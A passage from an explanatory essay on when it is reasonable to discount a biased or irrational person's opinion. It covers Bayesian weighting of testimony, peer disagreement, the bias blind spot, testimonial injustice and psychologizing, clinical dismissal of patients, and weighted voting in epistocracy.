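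The ruling gives some weight to the opinions of people the law had treated as unable to consent. But a resident who says she is happy may lose her safeguards as a result. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026) reports that disability charities are alarmed. Wells (2026) contends in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention except by the law of the land.

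Another concern is that someone who has lived behind a locked door for years may have stopped wanting to go out, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. The judges acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a resident agrees to her care or objects to it. Under the old rule, an outsider reviewed her situation however contented she seemed. Now, whether she gets that review may depend on how the staff who keep the door locked interpret her mood.

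## When is it reasonable to discount a biased person's opinion?

A gambler may have the right to spend his rent money on roulette, but nobody has to believe what he says about the odds. Poor reasoning can directly lower a person's credibility, because credibility is a matter of evidence. Being more credible doesn't by itself entitle anyone to extra votes, however. We also still have to work out how much to discount a person's opinion, and check that they are the one reasoning badly rather than us.

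### How much is a biased opinion worth?

Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, imagines a contest for high-school musicians in which Aksel and Kirsten both play. Suppose Maria arrives too late to hear either of them and thinks each is equally likely to have played better. The man next to her says Aksel did, and then she finds out he is Aksel's father. Suppose also that he would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false.

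The value of his opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier he is to say something if it is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 95 to 70, or about 1.36. Maria started with even odds that Aksel played better. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives her new odds of 1.36 to 1, or a probability of about 58%.

She would learn much more if the father said that Kirsten was better, because he rarely says such things:

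| What the father says | How often, if Aksel was better | How often, if Kirsten was better | Probability that Aksel was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aksel was better" | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| "Kirsten was better" | 5% | 30% | 14% |

If Maria ignored him because he is biased, she would stay at 50% in both cases and waste very good evidence in the second. Discounting him too heavily is a mistake about the evidence, and it might also wrong him. When we know about a bias, we should usually correct for it and keep listening. Sometimes this is easy. If a father always gives his son exactly two points too many out of ten, we can subtract two and treat the result as an impartial score.

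Ignoring someone's opinion completely makes sense only when the likelihood ratio is one, meaning that they are equally likely to give that opinion whether it is true or false. The gambler's predictions meet this condition because, on a fair wheel, he is just as likely to announce that red is due when the ball is about to land on black as when it is about to land on red. Betting against him would also be a mistake, since that would treat his predictions as evidence for black.

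We usually have to guess how biased a person is, and the guess affects how much weight to give their opinion. If Aksel's father gave false praise only 40% of the time, his praise would raise the probability to 70% instead of 58%. Maria can't work out which figure to use just from knowing that he is biased.

### When equals disagree

Now suppose Maria heard both performances and is 90% sure that Kirsten was better. The father's opinion should lower her confidence only to about 87%, using the original figures.

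Christensen contrasts this with a disagreement in a restaurant. Maria and her friend Tom have often split bills in their heads. When they disagreed, they checked with a calculator, and each was right about equally often. Tonight she thinks they owe $43 each and he thinks $45. If each of them is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and one of tonight's answers must be right, his answer should lower her confidence from 90% to 50%, even if her sum is correct.

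Philosophers call people like Maria and Tom epistemic peers because they are about equally well informed and equally good at answering the question. Conciliationists think that a peer's disagreement always gives us some reason to be less confident. Their opponents think that at least one of the peers can sometimes stay as confident as before. Nearly everyone agrees that Maria should doubt her sum, so the debate is about why, and about whether disagreements over politics or philosophy are similar.

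Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends Independence, the principle that we shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind our own view when deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with us. Maria can't argue that the answer is $43 and so Tom must have made a mistake, because her sum is what's in dispute. But she can discount Aksel's father's opinion, because she knew before anyone played that parents overrate their children.

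Independence doesn't always require people to back down. Suppose Maria has checked the bill several times on paper and with a calculator, and Tom says he has done the same but still gets $45. Christensen thinks she can keep most of her confidence, because two people who had both been so careful would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. Maria knows that she isn't joking or drunk, but she can't be as sure about Tom. This reasoning doesn't assume that $43 is the right answer, so Independence allows it.

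Repeated disagreement can also be a reason to distrust someone. In another of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, the rest are 1% accurate, and Maria is sure that hers is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on one true-or-false question, her confidence in her answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If it contradicts hers on 17 questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac, and she can go back to trusting her own. But she can do this only because she had good reason to trust her almanac more than his in the first place. People often trust their own minds more than other people's without such a reason.

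Thomas Kelly objects that conciliationists make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a 20% probability that some claim is true. One correctly settles on 20% and the other on 80%. If they both move to 50%, the one who reasoned well seems to get no credit for it. Christensen replies that both have responded properly to the disagreement, but only one responded properly to the original evidence, so they are equally confident without being equally rational. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it doesn't help the peers tell which of them reasoned well.

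Another worry is that Independence might force us to take everyone seriously. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who has learned from Elvis, by way of a waffle, that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man rejects almost everything we could use to assess him. Christensen replies that we should become less confident only insofar as we have a good independent reason to think the other person is reliable, and we have no such reason here. He says much the same about people who reject evolution because they trust a sacred text over science. The drawback is that the people who disagree with us most will find it hardest to earn our trust. A group with badly mistaken beliefs could use the same rule to ignore everyone outside it.

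Christensen accepts that philosophers should probably have few confident beliefs about controversial questions in their field, but most of them have not followed this advice. According to Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, conciliationism has had a largely negative reception, which is awkward for conciliationists because, on their own view, that reception is a reason for doubt. In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admits that he is probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than the view allows.

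### Four ways to show that an opponent is biased

Both sides of this debate agree that we can sometimes stay confident if we have good reason to think the other person is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this debunking. One of his examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who talked patiently about politics with his colleague Robert Nozick but never reached agreement. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" prevented Nozick from seeing certain things. Nozick could presumably have said the same about Putnam. Ballantyne considers four ways someone might try to show that the other person is the biased one.

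I might start from my own view and reason that since I am right, my opponent is wrong. She is as clever and well informed as I am and hasn't made a careless slip, so I conclude that she must be biased. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal. It violates Independence, and I could use it against anyone who disagrees with me, including people who know far more than I do, so I would never have to change my mind.

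**Pointing to overwhelming evidence.** Peter van Inwagen notes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are very clever and have seen the photographs from space. If they still think the Earth is flat, we can reasonably conclude that they believe it because of something other than the evidence. Ballantyne accepts this kind of argument but thinks we can rarely use it, because in most of the disagreements we care about, the evidence isn't so strong. The argument also requires that our opponents have the same evidence we do, and Levy's partisans, who trust misleading sources, may not.

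One way to discount someone's opinion is to identify something that biases people, as Maria does when she discounts Aksel's father because he is a father. But she should also ask whether anything counteracts the bias. He might be a professional judge of music contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne doubts that we usually look for such counteracting factors in people who disagree with us. We also sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, and we tend to explain what they do by their character instead of their circumstances. When a cyclist crashes, for example, we may think he is reckless when he was only late for an appointment. The same bias may also affect us, in which case we have given a reason to discount our own opinion too.

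It is also easy to find a bias behind almost any opinion. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* gives the example of a debate about colonizing the moon. Supporters may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike the idea because Donald Trump likes it. The people with the most at stake may also be the best informed. If King Edward and a Jew were debating whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to trust the Jew less because he had more to lose. The blogger thinks it is fair to mention a bias if the listener doesn't already know about it, if we can measure it, or if a less biased source is available. For instance, if a drug company paid for a study of its own drug, we can look for studies by other laboratories.

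If one side of a disagreement must be biased and ours isn't, the other side must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this sometimes lets him discount their disagreement to some extent. He could be right about himself, but anyone who argues like this needs a reliable way to tell whether they are biased, and psychologists have found that most people don't have one.

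### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people think they are less biased than others. The researchers described eight biases, such as taking credit for successes but not for failures, to 24 Stanford students. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students on average rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75.

Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But it was harder to explain as accurate self-assessment, since a whole class can't be less biased than its own average. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found a similar pattern.

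The students did rate themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastinate, to fear public speaking and to underestimate how long a task would take, though these differences could have been due to chance. People eventually notice failings like these, because the deadline passes or their hands shake, whereas a biased judgment usually feels just like an unbiased one.

In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student on a set of traits that included dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70% to 80% of people rate themselves as better than average. Only 19 of the 79 said they had overrated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. If only about half of the 91 students were really better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong.

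The last study tested whether people would see a bias in someone else and miss it in themselves. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done very well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. Students in these pairs rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. They rated their partner at 4.30 and themselves at 3.57. When the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead, the difference was not statistically significant.

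These studies were small, and most of the participants were Stanford students. But other researchers have also found the blind spot, even in children, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). Ballantyne describes later experiments in which people read or heard detailed reports of what others had been thinking. They believed the reports but still thought the others were more biased than themselves. doc.surf's wiki article *Bias blind spot* mentions early evidence that people who did well on tests of decision-making were no less prone to the blind spot.

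Feeling less biased than an opponent is weak evidence of being less biased. Suppose 90% of people who are less biased than average believe they are less biased than average, but 80% of people who are more biased than average believe the same about themselves. If the two groups are the same size, holding this belief raises the probability that it is true from 50% to only about 53%.

Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her judgment without her noticing. If she has calculated that she has enough fuel, she needs an oxygen detector to tell whether she can trust the result, because repeating the sum won't settle the matter. In an early experiment on low oxygen, two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. They turned blue and could hardly stand, yet one of them wrote indignantly that "some bastard has turned tap" when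 someone outside raised the pressure again.

It is hard to find a reliable way to detect one's own bias. Psychologists often advise people to argue against their first judgment, but those who try may end up more convinced that they were right. Some researchers are pessimistic about whether even psychologists who know the literature on bias can detect their own.

In *Bias*, Kelly suggests that unbiased people may be in a better position to stand firm, even if they can't prove that they are unbiased. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies with the case of Truenorth, who has a perfect inner compass but doesn't know it. He puts on a blindfold, and his friends spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks that Truenorth is reliable but no more rational than someone making a lucky guess.

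If his friends did tell him the results, he would have an excellent reason to trust his sense of direction. Someone who claims to be less biased than an opponent needs the same kind of evidence, such as a record of correct predictions or of sums that a calculator confirmed. The blind spot doesn't show that everyone is equally biased, so a person with such a record can reasonably discount the opinion of an opponent with a worse one.

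Most of us have no such record on the questions that divide us. Ballantyne concludes that we should hold some of our controversial views less confidently, because we can't dismiss our opponents as often as we would like. He also thinks we need better ways to judge bias, perhaps modelled on how journal editors step aside when they have a conflict of interest. He admits he isn't sure how this would work.

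### Judging arguments apart from their authors

People's biases matter most when we have only their word to rely on. If they also give an argument, we can often check it ourselves. Suppose the gambler says that anyone testing Wason's rule about vowels and even numbers must turn over the 7, because a vowel on the back would break the rule. We can confirm that he is right without considering his record at roulette.

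A poor reasoner may have more reason to doubt his own argument than his audience does. Christensen imagines being in a drug trial where there is a 50% chance he has taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem. But another person with the same problem can solve it herself, so it doesn't matter to her whether he took the pill.

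We can't always judge an argument separately from its author. If a proof has 20 steps and we are 99% sure of each one, with independent doubts about each, we should be only about 82% sure that the whole proof works. The author's record is then relevant, because a careful mathematician is less likely to have made a mistake that we missed. Some arguments also depend on things that only the speaker saw. If a gambler says the casino is cheating because he watched the croupier touch the wheel, we can't find out whether the croupier touched it by checking the gambler's logic.

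A biased person can also mislead us by leaving things out, even if she makes no mistakes. A lawyer will look for experts who support her client, as Ballantyne points out, so a juror may have reason to discount those experts' testimony even if none of them is biased. The juror can correct for this by finding out what the other side's experts think.

Discounting people's opinions is therefore a poor reason to ignore their arguments. Mill thought we earn the right to be confident by listening to everything others can say against us. Christensen is less optimistic, because able people can study all the same arguments and still disagree, but he agrees that we should listen. Aksel's father may be a poor judge of his son's playing, but if he says Kirsten left out sixteen bars, Maria can check a recording against the score.

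## Does dismissing someone as irrational wrong them?

The gambler comes home and tells his wife that the casino must be cheating, because he saw the croupier touch the wheel. "You only think that because you lost," she says. She has good reason to doubt his opinions about roulette, but her reply explains his belief without addressing what he saw. Even if she is right that he is unreliable, he may feel that she owed him an answer about the croupier.

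### When is low credibility unjust?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that a hearer can wrong a speaker by giving her less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice (*Testimonial Injustice*, 2007). Houlders and colleagues imagine Carla, a politician whose colleagues dismiss her policy views because they assume women can't be authorities on policy. Eventually she doubts herself and stops speaking up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that, for Fricker, this kind of injustice wrongs someone specifically as a knower. Carla would therefore have a complaint even if her colleagues happened to adopt the policy she wanted.

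Suppose a female mechanic tells a customer that his brakes are worn. She would say this 90% of the time if they were worn and 10% of the time if they weren't, so if he started with even odds, he should now be 90% sure. But because he thinks women know little about cars, he treats her as only one and a half times as likely to say it if the brakes are worn as if they aren't. This leaves him 60% sure, 30 percentage points lower than he should be.

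Maria did nothing like this when she discounted what Aksel's father said about the music contest. She relied on good evidence about parents and would have treated any other parent the same way. The father may be offended, but he would be asking for more credibility than he has earned. On Fricker's account, a poor reasoner doesn't suffer testimonial injustice merely because others notice that he reasons poorly.

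In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine questions whether prejudice matters as much as Fricker thinks. Perrine argues that many cases of discounting a speaker's word out of prejudice don't in themselves harm the speaker as a knower, and suggests that people can suffer this harm without any prejudice. Carelessness might be enough to cause it. Suppose a doctor knows that a third of patients with some illness misremember what drugs they take, so he doesn't bother to ask a patient with that illness, who has a list in her pocket. He is right about the group, but she can still complain that he could easily have found out more about her.

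### Setting aside a person's reasons

A hearer can also judge a speaker's reliability correctly and still refuse to engage with what she says. Flowerree's *When to Psychologize?* discusses one way of doing this. To psychologize someone is to set aside the reasons she gives for a belief or action and explain it by some other cause, such as hunger or racism.

Sometimes the other explanation is right. Jim says he rejected a job applicant, Kimi, for being loud and aggressive, and then says he hired Chad for being loud and aggressive. He sincerely denies that Kimi's sex influenced his decision. Flowerree would say that Jim is in bad faith, which means that the reason he gives either isn't what moves him or isn't enough to move him by itself, and that he would reject an accurate account of his motives. People can be in bad faith without knowing it.

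Flowerree objects to psychologizing because it silences people. If a friend makes a bad argument and we decide she is only saying it because she is tired, we don't consider the argument at all, as we would have to do to rebut it. Flowerree thinks this can wrong her even if we nod along and keep the thought to ourselves, just as it would be disrespectful to consult an expert and ignore everything he said.

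But people do get tired, and treating them as if they had no bodies isn't respectful either. In one of Flowerree's cases, a woman insists on driving to a restaurant an hour away. Her partner knows from long experience that she becomes stubborn when her blood sugar is dangerously low, and that she doesn't notice it, so the partner offers her a granola bar. In another case, Sarah tells her employee Brad that his work isn't good enough, and he decides that she is just hormonal. Either explanation could be true, since hormones and low blood sugar can both affect people's moods. The difference is that the partner has a good record of making this judgment about this person, while Brad is relying on a stereotype that people have long used to ignore women. Flowerree regards his response as a textbook case of testimonial injustice.

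Flowerree concludes that we may psychologize a sincere speaker only when we are in a position to know that she is in bad faith. If we psychologize her on excellent evidence of bad faith but turn out to be mistaken, we have still done wrong, though we have an excuse. Flowerree compares this to taking a colleague's lunch from the office fridge because somebody put your name on it.

This standard is demanding, and the speaker isn't the only person who can be harmed. If Jim's colleagues are 80% sure that he is treating women unfairly, they probably don't know that he is. But if they keep politely discussing whether loudness is a drawback, Kimi won't get the job. Flowerree can reply that considering an explanation is different from accepting it, so the colleagues may investigate how Jim treats other applicants. They might also remove him from the hiring decision in the meantime, which doesn't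 require them to determine his motives.

### What happens when we say it aloud?

Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, examines what happens when we tell people, or tell others about them, that hidden and disreputable motives explain what they say. Smyth calls this debunking, but it is closer to psychologizing someone aloud than to privately trusting a biased witness less.

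Smyth objects that debunking humiliates people. It hurts because it makes them look bad or untrustworthy. Explaining why someone says something isn't insulting in itself. If a colleague says that your advice comes from real concern and long experience, you will probably be pleased. We shouldn't humiliate others without good reason, so a debunker should be reasonably sure of the explanation, have a worthwhile aim, choose a method that will achieve it, and not do more harm than good.

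Calling angry students "snowflakes" usually fails the first test. A video of students demanding that a university fire a professor shows that they are angry. To call them oversensitive, we would also need to know that they get angry about almost anything and that the professor did nothing to deserve it. If our only evidence of this is that the professor did nothing wrong, we should argue about what the professor did. By contrast, Smyth thinks exposing a judge's bias is justified if the judge gives black defendants sentences 50% longer than others get for the same crimes and nothing else explains the difference.

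Even a correct explanation may not help the person it describes, because people who feel ashamed tend to become defensive. Smyth also thinks that debunking divides societies. A study of 50 years of data found that Americans' willingness to attribute motives such as selfishness and closed-mindedness to supporters of the other party rose five- to twentyfold. Debunking may have contributed, but the study doesn't show that it did, since people who already dislike each other will also debunk each other more.

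Smyth goes too far in claiming that debunking is always an attempt to humiliate. Someone who privately asks a friend whether jealousy might be affecting her advice could be trying to spare her a worse embarrassment. Smyth does recommend building trust and raising the possibility gently instead of announcing it as a fact.

### Worsnip's defence

In a March talk, *In Defense of Psychologizing*, Worsnip (2026) rejects both of these moral critiques. Worsnip argues that psychologizing isn't necessarily uncivil or disrespectful, and that it is often the only practical way to criticize someone, because rebutting the reasons people give can achieve only so much.

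Jim's case supports the second claim. Loudness might be a drawback in an employee or a strength, so someone who debated each decision with him separately could lose both arguments. The problem appears only when we compare the two decisions and ask what explains the difference, which means looking beyond his stated reasons. The same is true of the judge, who might have a respectable reason for every sentence.

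The first claim is plausible too. Everyone sometimes acts on motives they don't notice, so we don't treat Jim as an inferior by attributing one to him. We don't have to treat him as a patient either. Flowerree accepts that we can psychologize people and still blame them for deceiving themselves, and we don't usually blame people we regard as incapable of doing better.

However, psychologizing often seems like the only option when it isn't. People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, and someone who is losing an argument has a motive to decide that arguing is pointless. We should normally try rebuttal before concluding that it can't work.

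### The friend and the politician

Flowerree's main example is a lunch with an old friend who turns out to support a politician you despise. Your friend says she likes his policies on the economy, education and energy. When you bring up immigration and civil rights, she brushes aside what he says about them as just talk. You begin to suspect that she really supports him because she is racist and xenophobic, though she sincerely denies it.

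On Flowerree's view, you should set the suspicion aside and discuss your friend's reasons. She may be deceiving herself, but she may also honestly believe that nobody's rights are in danger, perhaps because she distrusts the sources that say otherwise. Even if people in dominant groups are often motivated to remain ignorant of racism, you could misjudge her by expecting bad faith. Suppose 70% of the politician's supporters from her background are in bad faith. If you assumed that all of them were, you would misjudge the other 30%, and you would have learned nothing about your friend in particular.

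Smyth would also ask what you hope to achieve. If you call your friend a racist over lunch, she will probably defend herself instead of reconsidering, and you may lose the friendship that gave you a chance to change her mind.

Worsnip's defence becomes stronger if the conversation continues for months. You could ask whether she would still support the politician if he carried out his threats against immigrants, or whether she would switch to a rival with the same economic policies and none of the threats. If she says that the threats would change her mind, and then finds a new excuse each time he carries one out, answering the latest excuse will achieve little. By then, her record may also give you enough evidence to know what moves her, which you don't have after a single lunch. In that case, Flowerree could accept the explanation too.

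You can still discount her predictions about what the politician will do if you have evidence that she is unreliable, but you need evidence about her motives to say that her reasons aren't really hers.

### Do strange beliefs disqualify people from a discussion?

Some beliefs seem so strange that people stop discussing them with the believer. Bortolotti (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, imagines Evie, a new lecturer who writes a string of numbers on the board and says the KGB told her last night that they are the meaning of the universe. Her students can still work out what she believes and perhaps predict what she will do, but they will probably stop treating her as someone they could learn from or make plans with. Bortolotti says people respond similarly to believers in conspiracy theories.

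One justification for dismissing people who hold irrational beliefs is that these beliefs come from faulty thinking, and so show that the believer's ability to seek and share knowledge is impaired. Bortolotti replies in three steps.

Psychologists have linked delusions and conspiracy beliefs to biases that almost everyone has, such as jumping to conclusions, wanting a quick and definite answer, assuming that someone intended whatever happened, and seeing causes where there are only coincidences. People with delusions or conspiracy beliefs usually show these biases more strongly.

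A bias is a tendency that certain situations bring out, especially stressful ones, and an otherwise healthy mind can have one, so a bias doesn't have to be a malfunction. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues similarly that the deficits some researchers have proposed to explain delusions don't show a malfunction in how people form beliefs.

Biases can also be useful. In Bortolotti's fable, Grasshopper wakes to find his winter seeds gone, sees a trail of them leading to the sleeping Beetle, and decides that Beetle ate them. Ant notices fallen leaves and broken branches and suggests that the wind scattered the seeds. Ant is more careful, but in a garden full of thieves, Grasshopper's suspicion might keep everyone fed.

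Bortolotti concludes that having these biases doesn't justify excluding people by default from inquiries related to their beliefs. The argument supports this, but it doesn't show that the believers are reliable. If Grasshopper blames a thief whenever seeds go missing, whatever happened to them, his accusation is no evidence of theft. Bortolotti also accepts that people may differ in how strong their biases are. Everyone forgets appointments sometimes, but a person who forgets half of them shouldn't keep the office diary. Bortolotti leaves aside other possible reasons for excluding someone.

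In *Why agency is not compromised by delusional or conspiracy beliefs*, Bortolotti (2025) writes that the goal is engagement, not agreement. This allows us to treat people differently depending on what we want from them. A health agency could reasonably refuse to let someone who thinks germs are a myth write its advice on infections, but still ask him why people like him distrust doctors.

### Disbelief in the clinic

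Not being heard can do more damage when the speaker needs help. In *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, Bortolotti (2025) discusses two cases from a study that filmed young people in mental health crises at UK emergency services.

University counsellors had referred Robert, who said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that Robert sometimes smiled, and asked about his plans for the evening. Robert mentioned sports club events he was now missing, and agreed that he wouldn't have ended his life that night. When the practitioner suggested there had been a misunderstanding, Robert said he was still suicidal. He left with advice to visit a self-help website and keep seeing his counsellors. He later returned to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose.

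Gemma had obsessive-compulsive disorder and told a practitioner she felt unable to eat. The practitioner encouraged her to eat whatever she fancied and to ask someone to sit with her at mealtimes. Three months later she had lost much more weight and met the criteria for anorexia. She thought nobody had taken her seriously because she hadn't looked underweight.

The practitioners challenged or reinterpreted what Robert and Gemma said about their own feelings before finding out why they said it. Bortolotti argues that this is poor medical practice as well as rude, because doctors lose information they need, and patients who don't feel heard are less likely to trust the service or come back. She doesn't claim that such conversations are typical, or that better ones would have kept Robert and Gemma well.

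Some psychiatrists worry that this sort of criticism would require them to believe everything patients tell them. Kious, Lewis and Kim describe a man who denies attempting suicide, although a blood test and his injuries suggest that he did. Bortolotti answers that justice requires doctors to avoid prejudice, but doesn't require them to believe whatever they are told. A doctor with evidence like this may doubt the patient, but should still hear him out.

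Robert's smiles were much weaker evidence, since unhappy people often smile out of politeness. But it isn't clear that the practitioner was prejudiced. Bortolotti mentions that practitioners may instead play down problems because specialist help is scarce and they want patients to manage on their own. If so, Robert may not have suffered testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, though he could still complain that nobody asked him enough questions.

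Patients who hear voices or have paranoid beliefs face a harder problem, because some of what they say is almost certainly false. Houlders and colleagues cite recorded consultations in which patients tried to discuss their symptoms and psychiatrists hesitated, answered with another question, or laughed. One patient asked why people didn't believe him when he said he was God. Houlders and colleagues think doctors can take such questions seriously without endorsing the belief. They also cite two patients whose clinical teams dismissed true beliefs as delusions. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to check whether a patient's belief is true before dismissing it.

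Being dismissed may be especially harmful to young people, because their sense of who they are is still forming. A patient whom doctors repeatedly ignore may conclude that her own experience isn't worth reporting. On the American Philosophical Association's blog, Bortolotti describes guidance her team developed for practitioners. It begins with acknowledging how hard things are, for example by saying "That is a scary thought", which a doctor can say without agreeing that the voices a patient hears are real. It ends with involving the young person in decisions about treatment. It would also be worth asking patients who lack the legal capacity to choose a treatment what they think of it, since they may be the only people who know how the last one made them feel.

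### Engaging with people and managing them

The philosopher Peter Strawson distinguished two ways of relating to people. When we take the participant stance, we reason with them, and we may resent what they do or feel grateful for it. When we take the objective stance, we see a person as someone to be treated or "to be managed or handled" (quoted in Bagnoli 2021, *The objective stance and the boundary problem*). If the gambler's wife stops arguing with him and hides the bank card, she has moved towards the objective stance.

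Explaining someone's attitude instead of debating it can seem disrespectful, but McCormick (2023) argues in *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs* that it doesn't have to be. Strawson thought we could sometimes take this objective stance toward ordinary adults without seeing them only in that way. McCormick borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife complains about the slow growth of some jasmine she praised a week earlier. Schroeder wonders whether she has had a bad day at work. McCormick thinks insisting on a debate about the jasmine would show less respect, because it would ignore the state she was in.

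McCormick applies this to beliefs that are clearly false. A friend might lose his job, spend months online, and come to believe parts of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping paedophiles in government. You won't be persuaded and don't have to pretend you might be, but you can still listen to him and try to understand what drew him to these ideas. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls this closed-minded engagement. Teachers do something similar when they are curious about a first-year student's reading of a text but don't expect it to change their own. McCormick doesn't think we always have to engage in this way, since it takes time and some people who spread such theories are lying.

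Fantl worries that closed-minded engagement is usually insincere. When we ask someone for his reasons, we seem to be inquiring together, and he may not realize that only he is expected to change his mind. If we tell him at the start, he will probably stop listening. McCormick replies that keeping quiet about something isn't the same as deceiving someone. We don't tell an angry friend straight away that his anger is unreasonable, and few people would call that a lie.

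This reply works as long as we don't give a false answer if the friend asks whether we might come to agree with him. But McCormick also hopes the friend will realize that he holds the belief partly because it gives him company or a sense of control. That is a psychologizing explanation, so Flowerree's warning applies. The friend may have joined QAnon out of loneliness, or he may have trusted the wrong website. It would be better to ask him why he believes it than to assume we already know.

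The gambler's wife could do the same. She can close her mind about whether red was due, because she knows how a roulette wheel works, but she should keep it open about what the croupier did, because she wasn't there.

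## Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

On election day the gambler's vote counts as much as his wife's, which may seem strange, since she rightly ignores his predictions about roulette. If the country is voting on whether to tax imported steel, and he reasons about trade as badly as he does about roulette, his mistake could raise prices for people who never agreed to rely on his judgment. Because voting gives people power over others, there may be a better case for taking the vote away from poor reasoners than for taking away their control over their own lives.

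### The case for unequal votes

Plato thought that questions about how to govern have true answers, but that most people can't work them out and will follow leaders who are good at manipulation. So he wanted philosophers to rule. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge.

Aristotle replied that a large group can judge better than its best member, just as a dinner many people contribute to can be better than one a single host pays for. Estlund gives the example of a standardized test, on which the top scorer would do even better by working with the next few. But this may show only that the wise should listen to other people. They could hold a public debate and then vote among themselves. Aristotle also made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would only do harm, though no human ruler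 seems likely to fit that description.

Mill proposed a compromise in which everyone would have at least one vote and educated people would have more. He feared that the largest class would otherwise pass laws in its own interest without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought political institutions should recognize that some opinions are worth more than others. Mill wanted extra votes to rest on grounds that a less educated voter "can comprehend", and it is easier to check whether someone has a degree than whether she is wise.

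Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues on behalf of the people who have to live with an election's results. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One ignored the trial, one relied on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted him for being a Muslim. It would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant were guilty. Brennan infers a "competence principle": nobody should lose life, liberty or property by force because of a decision that people made incompetently. Voters also help make high-stakes decisions that the government enforces, so he thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate. He suggests requiring people to pass an exam on the candidates and basic social science before they can vote.

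Juries differ from electorates in ways that weaken the analogy. A court can question twelve jurors and easily replace a bad one, who loses nothing important, whereas a citizen who fails a voting exam loses his share in decisions that will bind him for years. The party in power might also write the exam to exclude its opponents. Brennan recognizes this danger and suggests trying the exam first in a single American state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire. He claims only that epistocracy would be less unjust than letting incompetent people vote.

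### How much should a better judge's vote count?

If some people do judge better than others, we can calculate how much more their votes should count. Suppose a group faces a question with two possible answers. One of them is right, each is equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the group is most likely to be right if each vote has a weight proportional to

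log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. The fraction inside the brackets is the voter's odds of being right. Weighing the opinion of Aksel's father meant multiplying odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can add up the weights as we would add up votes.

| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
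| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, which means the group should count his vote for the other side.

Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time says that the steel tariff will cost more jobs than it saves, and several people who are each right 60% of the time disagree. If five people disagree with her, she has about a 54% chance of being right. If six do, her chance falls to about 44%. So the group should give her opinion more than five times as much weight as each of the others', but it shouldn't let her decide alone if six or more of them oppose her.

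In Shapley and Grofman's example, two members of a five-person group are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. If one of the two best judges decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. If everyone has one vote, it is right only 87.7% of the time. The best weighting of votes raises this to 92.7% by letting the two best judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

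Weighting votes unequally may bring little benefit in a large electorate. *One Person, One Weight* simulated large groups with different distributions of skill, and the best weights almost always produced the same decision as a simple majority.

We would also have to know how good each person's judgment is. If the expert is right only 80% of the time, her weight should be 1.39, and four people who are each right 60% of the time should together outweigh her. A group that thought she was right 90% of the time would wrongly side with her. Shapley and Grofman suggest looking at people's past predictions or asking voters to rate each other. We can check a prediction of tomorrow's gold price, but we often can't check whether a law was good.

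### What if voters make the same mistakes?

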